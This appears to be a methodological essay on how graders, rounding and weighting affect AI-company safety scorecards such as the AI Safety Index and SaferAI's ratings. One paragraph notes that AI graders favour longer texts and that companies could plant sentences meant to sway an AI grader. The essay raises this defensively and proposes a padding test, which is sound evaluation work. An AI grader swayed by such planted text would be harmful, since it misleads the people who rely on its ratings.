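The simplest way to estimate how many relevant passages the file misses is to have two people separately compile part of it, for example the evidence on governance for all five companies. Suppose one finds 40 relevant passages, the other finds 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The first person found 30 of the second's 36 passages, or 83%. If the first person found 83% of all relevant passages, there are about 40/0.83 = 48 in total. The combined list has 46, so about two are probably missing from both lists. The number missed is likely to be higher, because a passage that is hard to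 find is hard for both people.

Graders should receive the merged list with full quotations, and the framework itself. Where the file is blank, the compilers should note whether they searched and found nothing or did not search. Graders also need a "could not assess" option, or some will record missing evidence as a missing commitment.

Some evidence comes only from the companies. The Future of Life Institute highlights survey answers in its grading sheets and acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims. Organisers could ask panellists to grade each company on public documents first, then again after reading its survey answers. The difference would show how much a company gains by replying.

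### Choosing graders

It is better to draw the panel at random from a list of everyone who is qualified and willing, perhaps thirty people, with fixed numbers of technical researchers, governance scholars and other specialists. The organisers can then test whether the grades depend on who was picked by drawing a second panel the same way and comparing its grades with the first panel's. If they instead pick graders one by one from people they know, it is unclear what other panel the grades should match.

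Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at grading. Forum AI gives every candidate practice cases, some with known scores and some ambiguous. Goldfarb and colleagues say these cases are meant to test how thoroughly candidates reason, not whether their answers match the organisers'. This matters for reliability because panellists chosen for agreeing with the organisers would also agree with each other, even if their ratings were wrong.

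The rules on conflicts of interest should cover more than current employment. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies whether the outside groups that test their models have financial or governance ties to the company or depend on it commercially. Organisers could ask graders the same questions, and also whether they helped write any of the frameworks. Someone with a conflict over one company should stay off the panel altogether. If they skip only that company, its grade will come from a smaller group, which may be stricter or more lenient than the full panel.

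### Training on practice frameworks

Graders should practise on a few old or invented frameworks, including some of middling quality, before they see the real ones. Practice can reveal that someone has misread an item or uses the scale in an unusual way. In *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous capabilities in AI models, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 harmful responses. One scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale. If organisers see a pattern like this during practice, they can ask whether it reflects a high standard or a habit.

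Training is less useful for reducing differences in standards. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had practised together, yet the ICC for a single psychiatrist was only 0.27 across all factors.

Training can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If an organiser says at a practice session that a framework without a pause commitment can't earn more than a C, everyone present will follow the rule, but another panel won't know about it. Any such rule belongs in the rubric. A second panel should receive only the written materials and hold its own practice session.

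### Having everyone grade everything

Graders differ in how strict they are. In *FUSE*, the three experts' average scores for another set of 50 items were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 out of 100. If the strict expert had scored only half of those items, that half would have averaged about 59 and the other half about 62, even if both halves were equally good.

The AI Safety Index could have this problem, because the Future of Life Institute assigns graders to domains by expertise. Existential safety was the weakest domain in the Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic got a D+ there and a B- for its framework, a gap of 1.4 points on the usual American scale. If three people graded existential safety and one of them was a full letter stricter than the rest of the panel, the domain's average would fall by about 0.3 points, which would explain only part of the gap. If all three were that strict, it would explain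 most of the gap, but readers can't tell how strict the graders were.

A strict grader also affects companies unequally. The leaders lose up to a full letter from that grader, while companies that already have an F can't go any lower. The gap between the best and worst companies then looks smaller than it would with another panel.

The solution is a complete design, in which every grader grades every company on every part. This is realistic for safety frameworks, because only five companies in the Index have one. Doing the same for all 37 indicators is harder, because some need specialist knowledge. The organisers could instead have the whole panel grade one domain and use those grades to compare how strict the graders are. They would have to assume that graders who are strict about frameworks are also strict about whistleblowing policies.

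### How many graders are enough

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable an average becomes with more graders:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of a single grader and k is the number of graders. The results match the ICC for averages, but the formula also works for panels that don't exist yet, so organisers can use it with figures from a pilot.

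With the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27, seven graders would reach (7 × 0.27) / (1 + 6 × 0.27) = 0.72. The table shows other cases:

| Reliability of one grader | Three graders | Seven graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 3 |

Improving the rubric enough to raise a single grader's reliability from 0.27 to 0.50 would cut the number of graders needed from eleven to four. Qualified graders are scarce, so improving the rubric is usually easier than recruiting more of them.

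The formula gives odd results when graders disagree on principle. For the psychiatrists' least reliable factor, which had an ICC of 0.087, the average rating would need 42 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.80, and it would still be a compromise between different standards.

The formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. An ordinary reliability figure counts the errors they share through the evidence file as real differences between companies. Suppose a single grader's reliability is 0.50, of which 0.35 comes from real differences and 0.15 from errors in the file. By the formula, seven graders should reach 0.88, and a second panel of seven with the same file would indeed agree with them that well. But if the second panel had a separately compiled file with its own errors, the correlation between the two panels' averages would be

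0.35 / (0.50 + 0.50/7) = 0.61

Even a panel of unlimited size would reach a reliability of only 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Once a panel has seven members, a second evidence file can therefore be a better use of money than an eighth member.

### AI models as graders

An AI model can grade every framework in minutes and repeat the grading as often as needed, which makes it an attractive addition to a small panel. Researchers have compared AI graders with experts on several related tasks.

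*AIReg-Bench* (2025) covers the task most like grading a framework. Legal experts scored 120 excerpts for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and ten models scored the same excerpts. Even o3 mini, which agreed least with the experts' median, had a kappa of 0.62. Some models tended to score more leniently than the experts, although the researchers had written the prompts to discourage this. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

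*FUSE* found much more leniency. An AI grader ranked the items much as the three experts did on average, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 on the two sets, but it scored them about 24 points higher than the experts on one set and 18 points higher on the other. On the first set, the gap was largest for the items the experts considered most unsafe. A scorecard that used such a grader might rank companies roughly correctly but give them all higher letter grades than experts would.

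Calibrating a model to experts' judgments can help. Goldfarb and colleagues refined their AI graders to reproduce experts' labels as closely as possible. On new examples, the graders achieved F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 means that a grader flags exactly the cases the experts flagged. General-purpose models without this calibration did much worse on source quality, and repeatedly improving their instructions didn't close the gap. But calibration needs plenty of examples that experts have graded, and there are only about a dozen safety frameworks.

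High agreement among AI graders is only mildly encouraging. Naik and colleagues' three graders had an alpha of 0.85, which few human panels could match, but all three came from one family of models and had the same instructions. If they misunderstood a requirement in the same way, they would agree on the wrong rating. Models from different companies may share errors too, because they learn from much of the same text. Naik and colleagues cite a study of ten tasks in which agreement among models did predict agreement with people, but organisers still need to compare the models with experts on actual frameworks.

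AI graders also have weaknesses that companies could exploit. Goel and colleagues had to limit the length of research plans because AI graders favour longer texts, and a company can easily lengthen its framework. Organisers can test for this bias by padding a framework with repetition and checking whether its grade rises. A company could also include sentences meant to sway an AI grader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would also have a conflict of interest if their own models graded their frameworks.

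For now, AI models are better suited to helping the panel than to joining it. A model can search for passages that the people compiling the file missed, as an AI search tool did for the Transparency Index. A program can then confirm that each quotation exists, as one did for 99% of the quotations cited by Naik and colleagues' main panel. A person should judge whether the passage supports the grade, which Naik and colleagues have not tested. Models can also help draft the rubric. Experts approved 84% of the rubrics that Goel and colleagues used a model to extract from research papers, but those papers described completed studies, and no comparable record exists for safety frameworks.

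### A pilot

A pilot shows which rubric items fail before they affect a published grade. Twelve companies had a framework by 2025, so the organisers could pilot the rubric on eight and keep four for a later check. The eight should include pairs that are hard to separate, such as Meta's and Google DeepMind's, so that easy cases don't inflate agreement between raters.

Eight graders would be enough. The organisers divide them at random into two panels of four, which train separately from the same written materials. They also have two evidence files compiled separately, and give each file to two graders on each panel. Everyone grades alone. This produces 28 pairs of graders:

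| | Same file | Different files |
|---|---|---|
| **Same panel** | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| **Different panels** | 8 pairs | 8 pairs |

If graders with different files agree less than graders with the same file, the compilers need clearer instructions. If graders from different panels agree less than graders from the same panel, the panels probably picked up unwritten rules in training. If agreement is low everywhere, the problem is more likely to be the rubric or the graders' standards. At three hours per framework, the grading would take 192 hours, somewhat less than the 225 hours machine learning experts spent on Goel and colleagues' study.

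The organisers should decide in advance what result will make them revise an item. Naik and colleagues label any capability with an alpha below 0.667 "experimental", which applied to 10 of their 40. But one of the ten had a low alpha mainly because 74 of its 80 ratings were the same. With only eight frameworks, counting splits is simpler. For yes/no items, graders are split on a framework if at least two of the eight disagree with the majority, and a reasonable rule is to review any item with splits on two or more frameworks. If graders make independent mistakes 5% of the time, this rule would flag a sound item about 7% of the time. If an item is so unclear that they make mistakes 20% of the time, the rule would flag it about 96% of the time.

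For the adequacy grades, the organisers can use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how reliable a single grader must be for the panel to reach a target reliability. If the final panel will have seven members and the target is 0.80, a single grader needs a reliability of at least 0.36. An estimate from eight frameworks is rough, so a result just above 0.36 doesn't guarantee that the panel will reach 0.80.

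Organisers can use the graders' written reasons to decide what to do with an item that fails. If the graders understood the question differently, the organisers should rewrite it. If they understood it the same way but disagreed about how much a company should promise, new wording won't help. Goldfarb and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism" and refer such cases to a larger group of experts, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The vote gives the item a final label, but another group of experts could easily vote the other way.

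New graders should then try the revised rubric on the four remaining frameworks. Reusing the original graders or frameworks would not be a fair test, because the graders know which disagreements led to each change and the organisers wrote the new rules to fit those frameworks. Naik and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own results, since they revised their scheme several times after seeing how it rated the 30 agents. Any item that fails again can stay in the rubric as an experiment but should not count towards the grade.

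## Turning individual grades into a published result

The organisers have to combine the graders' grades. How they average, weight and round them can change a company's final letter grade or rank even if every individual grade stays the same.

### OpenAI's lost plus

OpenAI scored 2.28 overall in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index and received a C. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. It received a C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where its score appears to have been 2.31. If so, a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade.

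A single grader could have changed OpenAI's overall grade. If three people graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+, its overall score would have risen by 0.4 / (3 × 6) = 0.022, enough to keep the C+. The institute's report gives OpenAI both grades for the same score of 2.28, a C in its tables and a C+ in a sentence in the results.

The institute publishes the value of each letter but doesn't explain how it rounds scores to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, although it was only 0.04 short of a B-. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 in the winter edition earned a D-, although a D is worth 1.0. All 17 overall scores in the two editions fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached, while nine don't fit rounding to the nearest letter. The rule is an inference from the scores, though the institute does call the values "grade boundaries".

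Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as defensible, and it would change six of the nine summer grades:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
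| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed. Under the other rounding rule, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail.

Neighbouring grades on the scale are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except for D- and F, which are 0.7 apart. A grader who gives an F instead of a D- therefore lowers the average about twice as much as one who lowers any other grade by one step.

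### What the averages conceal

OpenAI's overall score hardly changed between the two editions, but its domain grades did. It rose one step in current harms and in existential safety, fell one step in governance and in information sharing, and fell two steps in risk assessment, from B to C+. The institute reports that OpenAI "now leads" in risk assessment, even though its grade is lower than it was in the winter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a C+, so OpenAI's lead must come from decimals that the institute doesn't publish.

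The institute seems to round domain grades down as well. If we convert each company's six domain letters to points and average them, all nine averages are below the companies' published overall scores, by 0.06 to 0.31 points.

Z.ai has the largest gap. Its overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain averages add up to about 5.3. If the institute rounds down, the C-, D- and D in its better domains can contribute at most 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.3 = 4.3, so the three domains with an F must contribute the remaining point. At least one grader therefore gave Z.ai a D- or better in a domain where its published grade is an F.

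### How uncertain one average is

Suppose seven graders assess a company and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about two steps on the letter scale. This figure is illustrative, because the institute doesn't publish the spread of its grades. The standard error of the average is then 0.7/√7 = 0.26. With seven graders, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the average, or plus or minus 0.65 points.

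If the panel's average for a company is 2.3, the average across all qualified graders could then be anywhere from 1.65 to 2.95, or from a D+ to a B- under the institute's apparent rounding rule. With three graders and the same spread, the interval would be plus or minus 1.74, which covers most of the scale.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the panel is a random sample of everyone who could have graded, and they leave out any errors the graders share from reading the same evidence file.

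### Comparing two companies

Wide intervals for two companies don't necessarily mean that the panel can't tell them apart. In this invented example, seven graders assess two companies, Hazel and Ivy:

| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | B | B- | C+ | C+ | C | C- | D+ | 2.19 |
| Ivy | B- | C+ | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | 1.90 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.29 |

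Hazel's interval runs from 1.65 to 2.72 and Ivy's from 1.34 to 2.46, so they overlap substantially. But six of the seven graders put Hazel ahead, and the other graded the two equally. The graders differ mainly in how strict they are, and a strict grader is strict with both companies. Subtracting each grader's grade for Ivy from their grade for Hazel therefore cancels out the strictness. The seven differences have a standard deviation of only 0.13, and the 95% interval for the average difference is 0.16 to 0.41.

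Readers can't do this for the Index, because they don't know any grader's pair of grades. They can only see what would follow from different spreads. The table assumes that all seven graders graded every domain, and the standard deviations are again illustrative:

| Spread of the graders' differences | OpenAI minus Google DeepMind (0.27) | Anthropic minus Meta (1.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 1.16 to 1.52 |
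| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.73 | 0.88 to 1.80 |
| 1.0 | −0.65 to 1.19 | 0.42 to 2.26 |

Anthropic's lead over Meta is clear even with the widest spread. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is clear only if the standard deviation is below about 0.29, so the graders would have to agree closely on how much better OpenAI is.

The same method would help with changes over time. Six of the seven summer graders had also served on the winter panel. The institute could compare the two grades each of them gave OpenAI, which would show whether the change of panel contributed to the fall of 0.03.

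### Intervals for ranks

Ranks look more precise than scores, because second place is second place whether the gap is large or tiny. If the graders' differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 for every pair of companies, the panel can separate two companies only when they are more than 0.46 points apart. A company's best possible rank then comes just after all the companies that are clearly ahead of it, and its worst comes just before all those that are clearly behind:

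| Company | Published rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4 to 8 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 5 to 9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 to 9 |

If anything, these ranges are too narrow, because nine companies make 36 pairs and a few pairs will look clearly different by chance. The institute could instead use the individual grades to bootstrap the ranks, resampling graders rather than companies.

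The institute's headline findings are that Mistral came "dead last" and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, among others. But Mistral is only 0.14 points behind DeepSeek. In the winter edition, fourth and sixth place were 0.07 points apart, so a small improvement was enough for Meta to pass the companies just above it. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh is better supported, because its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65.

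### Weights

The Index weights its six domains equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks only four. This choice hardly affects the order of the leaders. Google DeepMind doesn't have a better letter grade than OpenAI in any domain, so different weights are unlikely to put it ahead. xAI's rank depends more on the weighting. It has an F for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C-, and without that domain the three companies would be roughly level.

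The top of SaferAI's ranking is more sensitive to how the dimensions are weighted. The totals from Stelling and colleagues, which weight each of the four dimensions at 25%, put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and 3 on risk treatment, while OpenAI is 6 points ahead on identification and 7 on analysis. If governance counted for less than about 19% and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first.

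Nobody knows the right weights for the four dimensions, so it makes sense to try all of them. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, Anthropic ranks above OpenAI 57% of the time, and the two companies take the top two places about 97% of the time. SaferAI's data are therefore good evidence that these two frameworks meet more of its criteria than the others do, but almost no evidence about which of the two is first.

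The ranking also depends on the type of average used. An ordinary average lets a strong dimension make up for a weak one, which Alaga and colleagues warned against. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises uneven scores. It gives OpenAI 33.0 and Anthropic 32.4, which reverses their order.

Within a dimension, a criterion's weight depends on its place in SaferAI's hierarchy. Coverage of the risks in published research makes up 5% of the total (25% × 40% × 50%), while use of red teaming results (from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in the company's risk models makes up 0.6%. Reducing a company's score from 50% to 25% on the first criterion lowers its total by 1.25 points, compared with 0.15 on the second. Anthropic has 50% on the first, so one stricter judgment there would probably have put OpenAI ahead.

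### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also publishes a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best score on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that companies could do much better by copying one another, since the median company scores only 18%.

Grading errors push the ceiling up. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion, and each score independently has a 10% chance of being one step too high, at 50%, and a 10% chance of being one step too low, at 10%. The expected average is 26%, because the errors nearly cancel out. But the ceiling uses only the highest of the twelve scores, and the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%. The expected ceiling is therefore about 43%, even though every company deserves 25%.

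The bias is smaller where one company is far ahead. G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee and the next best company got 25%, so only an error in G42's own score would matter much. Most criteria have no such clear leader. SaferAI could remove most of the bias by having two people score every framework separately. One person's scores would identify the best company on each criterion, and the other person's score for that company would go into the ceiling.

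Readers may come across the ceiling as either 51% or 54%. The abstract and main results give 51%, while the appendix with the individual criteria gives 54%, even though all twelve companies have the same totals in both places. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation:

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |
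| With the appendix's figure for analysis | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

OpenAI's score for analysis is 28%, the highest of any single company. A ceiling should combine the best scores from all the companies, as the appendix does. Its ceilings are 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into practice, which give 39% when weighted at 35% and 65%. So 54% is almost certainly the correct figure, and 51% almost certainly comes from someone copying the wrong column, not from a change in the frameworks or in how strictly they were graded.

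### Medians, means and split panels

The Index uses the mean, so one grader can change the result considerably. If one of seven graders changes a C to an F, the mean falls by 0.29, nearly a full step. The median, the middle grade when all seven are in order, usually stays the same. Using the median therefore protects a company from a grader who misread the file or who gives an F to make a point.

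But a single changed grade can move the median a long way. If four graders give a B and three give a D, the median is a B and the mean is 2.14. If one of the four switches to a D, the median drops two whole letters, while the mean only falls to 1.86. The median is also less precise when grades follow a bell curve, since the median of seven grades is then about as precise as the mean of five. For a small panel with a well-run evidence check, the mean is the better choice.

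A single published grade doesn't show whether the graders were split. If three graders give a B, one gives a C and three give a D, the published grade is a C, which only one of the seven gave. A scorecard could borrow the RAND/UCLA method's rule for split panels. If three of seven graders give a B or better and three give a D or worse, the organisers would print "split between B and D" and summarise each side's reasons. They could still use the mean in the overall score, as long as they mark it.

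### Confidential grades

All of these calculations require the individual grades, which the Future of Life Institute keeps confidential. A grader who collaborates with a company, depends on it for access to models or has students who want to work there might hesitate to give it an F under their own name. Publishing the grades would make them easier to check, but less honest if it made graders more lenient.

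Replacing graders' names with codes wouldn't protect their anonymity very well. The institute names its seven panel members and assigns them domains by expertise, so a code that appears only under governance already narrows down who the grader could be. A grader who covers every domain would have 54 grades under one code, and would be easy to identify from them if they had said publicly that a particular company deserves to fail.

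A safer option is to publish how many graders gave each letter, for each company and domain, without linking one company's grades to another's. Readers could then see every split and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't depend on who gave which grade. They couldn't calculate the differences between companies, but the institute could do this and publish the intervals. Counts reveal everyone's grade when the panel is unanimous. This matters most when only three people graded a domain, so the institute could then combine neighbouring letters or withhold the counts.

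SaferAI has less reason for secrecy because its researchers sign the paper and publish their final scores. They could also publish the scores the first scorer gave before the review, which would show how many the reviewers changed.

### A reporting checklist

Three guides from other fields cover most of what a scorecard should report. Kottner and colleagues (2011) wrote the *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* (GRRAS) for studies in which several people rate the same things. ACCORD, by Gattrell and colleagues (2024), is a similar guideline for Delphi studies and other consensus methods in medicine. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine many measures into one index. The checklist below adapts their advice to scorecards:

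| What to report | Based on | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the organisers chose the graders | GRRAS, ACCORD | Yes | Partly: its own researchers, without selection criteria |
| How many people graded each item | GRRAS | No | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | ACCORD | General statement | Yes, for G42 |
| Whether graders worked separately | GRRAS | Not stated | Yes: reviewers checked existing scores |
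| What counts as enough agreement | ACCORD | Not applicable: no attempt at consensus | No: "minimal" disagreement, undefined |
| Agreement before discussion, with an interval | GRRAS | No | No |
| How missing evidence affects a grade | OECD | Left to the graders | Yes: 0% if the framework doesn't mention the criterion |
| Weights, with reasons | OECD | Equal between domains, up to the graders within them | All weights, with reasons only in general terms |
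| How scores become letters | OECD | Letter values but no rounding rule | Not applicable |
| Whether other weights change the ranking | OECD | No | No |
| Uncertainty of scores and ranks | GRRAS, OECD | No | No |
| Individual grades | GRRAS, OECD | No | Final scores with reasons, but not the first scores |

The institute could fill nearly all of its gaps using grades it already has. SaferAI could publish a test of its weights now, but it would need a second, separate set of scores to report agreement.

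Most of the results would fit on one line per company. Hazel's line could be "C, average 2.19 (95% interval 1.65 to 2.72), seven graders (one B, one B-, two C+, one C, one C-, one D+), ahead of Ivy by 0.16 to 0.41."
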